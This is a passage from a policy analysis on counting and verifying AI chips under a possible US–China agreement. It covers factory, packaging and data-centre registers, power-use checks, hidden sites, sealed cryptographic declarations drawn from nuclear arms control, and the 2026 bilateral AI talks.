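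Harack and colleagues consider checks on the supply chain important for many agreements, but only sketch them and refer readers to other work. They warn that nobody can verify the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on security features inside the chip, but it matters much less for a count, because an inspector only has to know that the object is an AI chip and which one it is.

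The draft treaty has the strictest rule. Its Article VI would have inspectors follow each chip from the production of its logic dies and memory, through testing, packaging and sale, until a declared data centre installs it. If this monitoring was not feasible or not in place, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body approved new arrangements. The treaty's council could also cap annual production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly suggests that inspectors check whether a factory keeps to a maximum output or makes only authorised designs.

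The threat of a halt would give a chipmaker a strong reason to let inspectors in. It would also give the United States and China power over each other's industry. Both could veto the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently keep a factory closed by blocking its approval. The rule would do nothing about a country that never joined. Members would by default refuse to sell such a country AI chips or the machines to make them, but China already faces similar restrictions and still makes chips.

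If governments could not monitor production, they could instead ban all new AI chips, an option that If Anyone Builds It mentions in its notes. They would still need inspectors to check that the factories had closed or switched to other products.

None of these proposals treats a secret factory as the main danger. Scher and Thiergart think a covert supply chain would be very difficult to build, and that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work may be enough to detect one. Harack and colleagues, who are a little more cautious, warn that secret production would make an account based on known chips misleading, but add that the money and engineers a country commits to its known factories are not available for hidden ones. Satellite images can also help detect new plants under construction and, together with electricity data, confirm that an old one has shut down.

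For China, unreported output from a known factory seems a more realistic problem than a secret factory. Analysts already know about Huawei's two new plants, and it is easier to find a plant than to learn how many chips it makes.

### Machines, memory and packaging

If inspectors cannot enter a factory, they can try to estimate its maximum output from what it buys. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with memory, logic dies, packaging and EUV lithography machines. EUV machines look ideal for this because only ASML makes them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that tracking such bottlenecks would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years.

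That now looks too optimistic for China, whose chipmakers can do without EUV. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, report that China's several hundred older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. An official who tracked only EUV machines would miss all these dies.

Adding DUV machines to the account would help, but the same machine can print circuits for phones, cars and AI accelerators, so a list of machines shows only the most a factory could make. To work out what it did make, inspectors would also need to know how many wafers went to each product.

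Tracking the machines also conflicts with trying to disable them. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to restrict the servicing of DUV machines already in China. This might slow Huawei down. But a supplier that services a machine presumably knows where it is and roughly how heavily the factory uses it, and a government that forbids the visits gives up that information.

As described earlier, many Ascend chips probably lack high-bandwidth memory, so tracking that memory would miss them. The draft treaty's notes have a related weakness because they suggest that inspectors identify AI chips partly by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory. The notes also mention specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, which are a better test for a chip like the 950PR.

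Packaging is a more promising stage for counting chips. Every chip goes through it, regardless of which machine printed the dies or what memory sits beside them, and the packaged chip is the unit that customers install. A packaging plant's records could link each package number to the numbers of its dies, which would also solve the problem of one chip having several identifiers.

Governments already impose duties at this stage. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the US rule requires chip factories and outside packaging companies to carry out extra checks. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to see what factories were making because the factories had struggled to notice when a customer misdescribed a design. The rule applies only to exports of advanced AI chips, so a Chinese plant that packages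 Huawei's chips for Chinese customers does not report to BIS.

Extending the tracking back to raw materials would probably add little. Scher and Thiergart give the tracking of materials and components a medium rating and estimate that it would take one to three years to set up. They doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

### Registration at installation

A data centre can register a chip without help from the chip's maker. The operator would enter every AI chip in a register when it arrived, whether Nvidia, Google or Huawei had made it, much as a US gun dealer puts a serial number on a home-made pistol that comes into the shop.

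Installation is therefore the only entry point that could cover some of Huawei's chips without Beijing's consent. Malaysia, for example, could require data centres on its territory to register their Ascend chips and let inspectors see them. Owners would first need some assurance that the United States would not use the register to prosecute them. The Chinese government would still have to agree to cover the chips in China, which are the great majority.

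The draft treaty would require registration for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Twenty-one of Huawei's 910Cs would be enough to exceed that threshold, and a separate limit on total memory might cover smaller groups. Each government would submit a register showing the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

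Scher and Thiergart think governments could create a register of chip owners and locations in less than a year, but they warn that ordinary serial numbers are not secure against a determined state. For registers that inspectors update only occasionally, Harack and colleagues propose that an inspector stick glitter to the hardware and photograph it. The random pattern is very hard to reproduce, so a later inspector can check it against the photograph. With their own mark on the hardware, inspectors would no longer have to trust the number that Huawei's software displays.

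Harack and colleagues consider frequent inspections of every chip infeasible because there are millions of them. They would have human inspectors check each data centre thoroughly at the start, return after repairs or when another government raises a suspicion, and carry out random checks.

Random checks can reveal a shortage without a full count. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips, but 100 of them are missing. If inspectors pick 300 entries from the register at random and look for those chips, the chance that they find all 300 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. They would therefore detect the shortage 95% of the time after checking only 3% of the declared chips. Much smaller shortages are harder to detect. If only ten chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 2,600 for the same chance of detecting it.

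To find unregistered chips, inspectors have to choose racks in the building at random and check the chips they find against the register, because a sample drawn from the register would include only registered chips. They also need to know that they have seen the whole building, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checks for hidden rooms. Between visits, cameras and guarded gates could show whether anyone was bringing chips in or taking them out. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of monitoring could be ready within two years.

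The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 nuclear verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts (MW). An agency as active as the IAEA could visit each of these about six times a year. If the threshold were 1 MW, enough for very roughly 1,000 H100s, the agency would have thousands or tens of thousands of sites to cover, and many would go more than a year without a visit. The data-centre estimates are from 2023, so the numbers will have grown since.

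Most of those data centres contain no AI chips, so inspectors would have less work once they had ruled those out. Qualified people would still be scarce at first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive. It notes that the United States has no system for accrediting outside auditors to check exported chips, and that such a system could help BIS check more of them.

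### What a power meter can show

Inspectors can check the register against a data centre's electricity use without opening a server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip including cooling and other equipment. If a site declares 5,000 H100s but draws 9 MW, the extra 3 MW could be powering up to 2,500 undeclared H100s, but it could also be powering ordinary servers or an inefficient cooling system. Inspectors would have to visit the site to find out.

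A data centre's power supply can also set an upper limit on the number of chips it runs. A building whose cables and generators can deliver only 6 MW cannot run many more than 5,000 H100s at full power, whatever its owner says. The limit applies only to running chips, since stored chips use no electricity.

The estimate also depends on the chip model. Computing power per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years the same 6 MW could support roughly four times as much computing. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method works poorly in buildings that mix old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other hardware. The draft treaty asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, partly to make this kind of check easier.

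### Data centres that nobody declares

All of these checks start from a building that inspectors know about, so they would miss a data centre that a government had hidden. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to conceal because of their size, heat and power lines. They think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000, but they are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

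*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is less confident about the large sites. It agrees that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but concludes that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site of that size if its owner was actively trying to conceal it. How much inspectors could find would depend on their access, for instance whether they could fly over the country or get data from its electricity companies.

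A government could also avoid large sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run that spreads 100,000 H100s across 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. They think a government could probably hide each one, since it would draw only 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the work made training 30% more expensive, a government could afford it.

For this reason they recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret buildings. If inspectors know a plant shipped 100,000 chips but can find only 80,000 in declared data centres, they know 20,000 are missing, even if they don't know where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly says that custody records and whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer used many small sites.

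The factory and data-centre counts are much more useful together. Inspectors would know from a factory count alone how many chips existed but not where they went, and they could not tell from a data-centre count alone whether any were missing.

### Chips that already exist

A factory count can only cover chips made after inspectors arrive. For older chips, governments would have to make a one-off baseline declaration, which is the weakest part of the overall count.

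Any error in the baseline carries into every later calculation, because the baseline is the opening stock. Suppose a country has a million chips but declares 900,000. Over the next year its factories make 500,000 under perfect supervision, and all of them go to declared data centres. Inspectors expect to find 1.4 million chips, and they do. The totals will keep matching every year, even though 100,000 chips are left out of the count.

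Scher and colleagues would check the baseline against several years of sales records from chipmakers, including Huawei, and from server makers. They would also use interviews with technicians, satellite images and electricity data. Governments could pay owners for their chips or offer cheap power to those who move them into monitored buildings. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody can repair them and use them elsewhere.

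The treaty's drafters expect sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents to come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The search for groups of between 16 and 100 would continue for about two years. Yet the treaty text requires a register of all these groups within 120 days, so the first register would probably be incomplete even if monitoring kept to the drafters' timetable.

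*How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. It estimates that investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. It uses that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit depends on the accuracy of the production figures, and Huawei's could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips.

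Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. A buyer who obtained chips illegally has little reason to declare them, and the seller's records may list a different buyer.

Scher and colleagues argue that the baseline still matters even though newer chips will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, 10,000 hidden chips could do work that had previously required 90,000. For anyone worried about a secret project to build dangerous AI, this is a good argument for attempting the baseline despite its gaps. A government that only wanted to know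 its rival's share of computing power could reasonably worry less about the baseline.

### Trade and military secrets

The most serious objection to these inspections is that inspectors learn things they were not sent to find. Chipmakers guard their production methods closely, and armed forces do not want rivals to know where their computers are. Harack and colleagues point out that such fears have damaged verification before. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he worried that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might have seen the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

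One answer is to keep inspectors outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, US and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of certain missile plants, where they could weigh the larger vehicles that left and in some cases X-ray them. A chip factory would be harder to monitor this way because a van can carry thousands of chips, whereas a missile needs a large vehicle. Scher and colleagues also concede that it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip does.

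Some checks inside a data centre expose very little of the owner's information. Harack and colleagues argue that most seals and other devices that show tampering would have no effect on the owner's security. Power readings are also fairly safe if inspectors see only totals, but very detailed readings from a single chip can leak the data it is processing.

For military sites, the draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres built into shipping containers. Inspectors would examine and seal a container, and the armed forces could then move it to a secret location while the monitoring equipment inside kept working. This would let a government account for its chips without revealing their location, but nobody has yet shown that it would work. A simpler precaution is to build AI data centres away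 from military bases.

The choice is harder at factories, because the best check on their accounts would reveal one of their most valuable secrets. Inspectors who counted the rejected dies would learn SMIC's yield, which the US government would like to know because it shows how well export controls are working. If they counted only finished chips, the yield would stay secret, but the factory could hide good dies among the rejects.

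An independent agency might be able to examine the scrap and report only whether the account balanced. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and the agency still publishes detailed reports. The draft treaty would make such an arrangement harder to trust because it also supports separate verification by the United States and China. An American inspector could then learn SMIC's yield while working for the government that decides which machines SMIC may buy.

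## Reconciling chip registers kept by rival states

If the United States and China could not agree on an inspectorate that both trusted, each could keep its own register of the AI chips on its territory. If neither would adopt the other's marks, Huawei and Nvidia would keep numbering their chips in their own ways, and each government would record them as it liked. The two governments could still compare registers, but they would need some common definitions and would have to decide how much to show each other.

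### What they would have to exchange

Differences in definitions matter more than differences in serial numbers. The governments would need to agree on whether to count dies or packages, which processors qualify as AI chips, the date of the count, and when to stop counting a scrapped chip.

Chips sold from one country to the other need more care because they may end up with two identifying numbers. If a Chinese data centre buys 10,000 American chips and China gives them new numbers, the governments would need a table linking each chip's two numbers. Without it, an inspector who read the American number might report a registered chip as unregistered.

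Each government could disclose its chip totals, its full list of serial numbers, or a sealed list that it opens one record at a time.

| What they exchange | What the rival learns | What the rival can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Number of chips of each type | Whether the account balances | No clue to which chips are missing |
| Sealed lists | Individual records, after a challenge | Whether those records are accurate and unaltered | Unopened records stay untested |
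| Full serial lists | Every declared chip and its location | Any chip that inspectors find | Loss of secrecy |

Totals are enough for the stocktaking sum, but even disclosing them would be a large concession for China, which does not disclose its chip output. Full lists would let inspectors check any chip they came across, but would also show the United States where every declared Chinese AI data centre is. China could not take that information back if relations worsened.

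*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes the same difficulty in nuclear talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that this would give the United States a list of targets. The paper proposes a sealed list, building on a 2005 suggestion by a US National Academy of Sciences committee.

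### How to seal a list

The seal is a cryptographic commitment, which lets a state fix the contents of a declaration now and reveal them later. It depends on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of, say, 256 bits. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string. For a Chinese chip register, the procedure would be:

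1. China writes a separate record for each data centre, with its location and the types and serial numbers of its chips.
2. It adds to each record a long random number of its own and another that the United States has supplied.
3. It hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This is the root.
4. It gives the United States the root and nothing else.
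5. When the United States challenges a data centre, China hands over that record, its random numbers, and the few neighbouring hashes that lead from it to the root.
6. The United States repeats the calculation. If the result matches the root it already holds, China has not altered the record since sealing it.

Without China's random number, American officials could work out the chip count in a record that gave only a location and a count by hashing every plausible count and seeing which one matched. Including the American number proves that China sealed the record after receiving that number.

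With 1,024 data centres, opening one record takes only ten neighbouring hashes, and the other 1,023 records stay sealed. China could also seal each record in layers, revealing a site's location first and its chip numbers just before an inspection. Philippe and colleagues use similar layers for the number of warheads at a storage site.

A list of data centres is little help if the United States suspects a place that isn't on it. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over the map of North Korea and seal a record for every point, including the empty ones. If the United States names a suspicious location, North Korea has to open the record for it. North Korea thereby either confirms a declared site or declares that nothing is there, which an inspection can test. A similar grid over China would have roughly eight million points, which a computer could still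 handle easily.

Both governments must also trust the hash function. A state that had designed one might know a secret way to make two different records give the same hash, and could then swap a false record for the one it had sealed. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, address this problem in a design for the United States and Russia. Each country picks its own function, and they put the two hashes side by side, so a cheat would need two different records that match under both functions. This guards against swaps but protects secrecy less reliably, since a flaw in either function might reveal something about a record's contents. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that protect against both swaps and leaks. China has its own standard hash function, SM3, so it could take part on the same terms as Russia.

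The seal stops China from changing its declaration later, but China could still seal a false one. Having to seal the list before it knows which records the United States will challenge should deter it from doing so. If 20 of 1,000 records were false and inspectors chose 100 at random, they would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one false record. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself, starting with sites already known or less sensitive. In that case, a run of accurate records would be weak evidence about the rest.

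### Following each item under seal

Perry and Zhukov go further and propose tracking each warhead through its life. The United States and Russia would keep their existing warhead databases, and each would send the other a new commitment whenever it moved, repaired or dismantled a warhead. Each commitment would come with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. The rule might be that certain work takes place only at designated sites. At agreed intervals, each side could ask the other to open chosen fields. In one of their examples, Russia learns that a sealed update records maintenance in Texas, but not who did the work. The research centre behind the project showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

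A zero-knowledge proof could show that the sealed records of all the data centres add up to the declared total. The United States could then use that total to reconcile the registers without seeing the records behind it.

The quality of the original data is a bigger worry for chips than for warheads. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries keep their warhead databases accurate because a false second set of books could make them lose track of their own weapons. That is persuasive for warheads, but a lost chip costs a company some money and endangers nobody. The Chinese government also may not have a national chip database, so it might first have to build one from the records of Huawei and its customers.

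### An invented reconciliation

The account below is invented. It shows what two governments could and could not conclude after exchanging totals and letting inspectors carry out a census.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Production | + 1,500,000 |
| Imports | + 300,000 |
| Exports | − 50,000 |
| Retirements | − 50,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 2,700,000 |
| Census | 2,550,000 |
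| Gap | 150,000 |

The gap would equal about 88,000 H100s at the average computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips, so the rival government would want to know whether the chips are really missing.

Suppose the production figure has a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of 5%, the census has one of 3%, and the other entries are exact. The errors are then 75,000 and 76,500 chips. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

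√(75,000² + 76,500²) ≈ 107,000

The gap of 150,000 chips is about 1.4 times the standard error of 107,000. Even if no chips were missing, random errors would produce an apparent shortage at least this large about 8% of the time. The gap justifies asking questions, but it is weak evidence for accusing a nuclear power of cheating.

The governments might agree to treat only a shortage of at least two standard errors, about 214,000 chips, as a possible violation. A country that reported honestly would then trigger a false alarm about 2% of the time. But if a country had diverted 150,000 of its declared chips, the measured shortage would exceed 214,000 only about 27% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more cheating but also cause more false alarms.

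Waiting for more data has limited value. If the same entries and the same shortage recurred for four years, the total gap would reach 600,000 chips, but the census error would grow with the stock and the production errors would accumulate. The gap would then be about 2.3 standard errors. Uncertainty about the opening stock also weakens the evidence, and a 5% error there would reduce the first year's gap to 1.3 standard errors.

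Better records help much more. If serial lists and factory inspections cut both errors to 1%, the original gap would be about five standard errors, and chance would no longer plausibly explain it.

### Correct and complete declarations

These calculations allow for honest mistakes, but they can't reveal chips that a government leaves out of both records. Suppose the country in the example had made 1.7 million chips, declared 1.5 million, and put the other 200,000 in a building it left out of the census. The expected stock would still be 2.7 million, and the census would still find 2.55 million. Inspectors might spend months resolving the 150,000-chip gap and never learn of the hidden chips, which would be equivalent to about 117,000 H100s.

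Nuclear inspectors, who have dealt with this problem for decades, call a declaration correct if the items in it are as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Reconciling registers mostly tests whether a declaration is correct.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA built its early inspections around the facilities that states declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War despite the inspections. Checking the declared material more carefully would not have solved the problem, because the inspectors needed to look for undeclared facilities.

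Governments responded by strengthening the system. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, states also declare some non-nuclear facilities, and it is politically much easier for the IAEA to inspect a suspicious site. The IAEA also receives tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker found no known major failures of this stronger system, although such a review cannot include undiscovered ones.

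Copying the system for chips would be harder in one respect, because uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Chips emit nothing so distinctive, so evidence of missing ones would have to come from outside the state's own records, such as from wafer purchases, electricity use or a whistleblower. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure gives a state an interest in making a complete declaration from the start. Their argument is convincing for a huge data centre, but much less so for a small one that nobody is likely to suspect.

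### What might persuade China, or put it off

China has already objected to American technology that might reveal where China's chips are. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator referred to US lawmakers who wanted "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. It also said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature. Nvidia replied that its products have no backdoors for remote access or control, according to Qian's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (2025).

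After this episode, it is hard to imagine China accepting a scheme that relied on American location software, such as the pings that the Chip Security Act would allow. The episode is weaker evidence that China would reject a register run by its own officials. A sealed list needs no foreign device inside a Chinese data centre, although inspectors would still have to visit to check it.

The United States could offer access to its chips in return, but China's response to the H20 also raises doubts about how much it would value that offer. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that in August 2025, shortly after the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China, Chinese authorities were urging local companies to avoid it, especially for government or national security work. A government that discourages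 its companies from buying a chip probably won't give up much for permission to import it.

Offering China more powerful chips may be a better incentive. Chinese companies already train models on advanced chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, and Huawei says it cannot meet demand at home. Washington could offer to license the sale of a set number of chips if China registered them and let inspectors confirm where they were. China might accept this more readily than a register of Huawei's output, since the American seller would already know how many chips it had supplied. The offer will become less attractive as Huawei's own chips improve.

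US policy has been moving in the opposite direction. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes technology threats or takes action against Beijing before such meetings. The US could later trade the restrictions away, but the proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would rule out one of the most valuable things it could offer.

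### What the United States would have to disclose

China would have little reason to register its chips unless the United States registered its own, including the custom chips in cloud companies' own data centres. The Chip Security Act would not cover chips in the United States, so the US government would need new powers to collect the figures China would want in exchange.

Allowing both countries the same percentage error would also favour the United States. An error of 5% in Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's output for the year. Nvidia sells many of its chips abroad, but the imbalance would still be large after subtracting exports. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for the error to be limited in H100-equivalents instead, which would force American companies to count much more precisely than Chinese ones.

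The United States would gain a declared figure for Chinese production to compare with outside estimates, which vary widely. American officials might object that leaks and company announcements would probably expose a false US declaration sooner than a false Chinese one. They would also worry about revealing military data centres, though sealed records would reduce that risk.

### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

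The two governments now discuss AI regularly, but on subjects other than chip registers. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither mentions chip counts or registers.

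On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of the American position. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

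China prefers to work through the United Nations. In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson called the UN the main channel for AI governance but said China was willing to keep talking to the United States directly. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. In a longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), 杨 and 王 add that Trump named super intelligence as an area for closer cooperation.

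Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government can make that promise without revealing anything about its computers. The incident channel involves a little more disclosure, but each side presumably decides what to report. A register would require both governments to account for every chip they have on a fixed date.

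The stated positions leave some room for a bilateral register. It would not be a global rule of the kind Trump opposes, and China has accepted direct talks alongside the UN. But Trump would have to require American companies to report, and Xi would have to disclose figures about an industry that Washington is trying to hold back. Neither has publicly offered to do so in these talks. The two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship and may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

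The governments could start by exchanging roots, before they agree on any inspections. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, looked for early steps of this kind because most states are reluctant to declare their warheads. If China and the United States each sealed a list of their chips now, neither would learn anything about the other's stock, but both would fix their opening figures while sales records were still recent. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

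Either country could also seal its chip register without a partner. UNIDIR (2025) describes a similar approach for missiles in a report on demonstrative verification, in which a state offers evidence that it is keeping a promise of its own. A government could limit its deployed missiles and prove it without a treaty. It would seal a declaration of its silos, let a public random number generator choose some of them, and show by satellite that those it had declared empty were empty. Satellites cannot count the chips inside a building, so a government that sealed its chip register this way would still have to let outsiders in before a rival had much reason to believe it.
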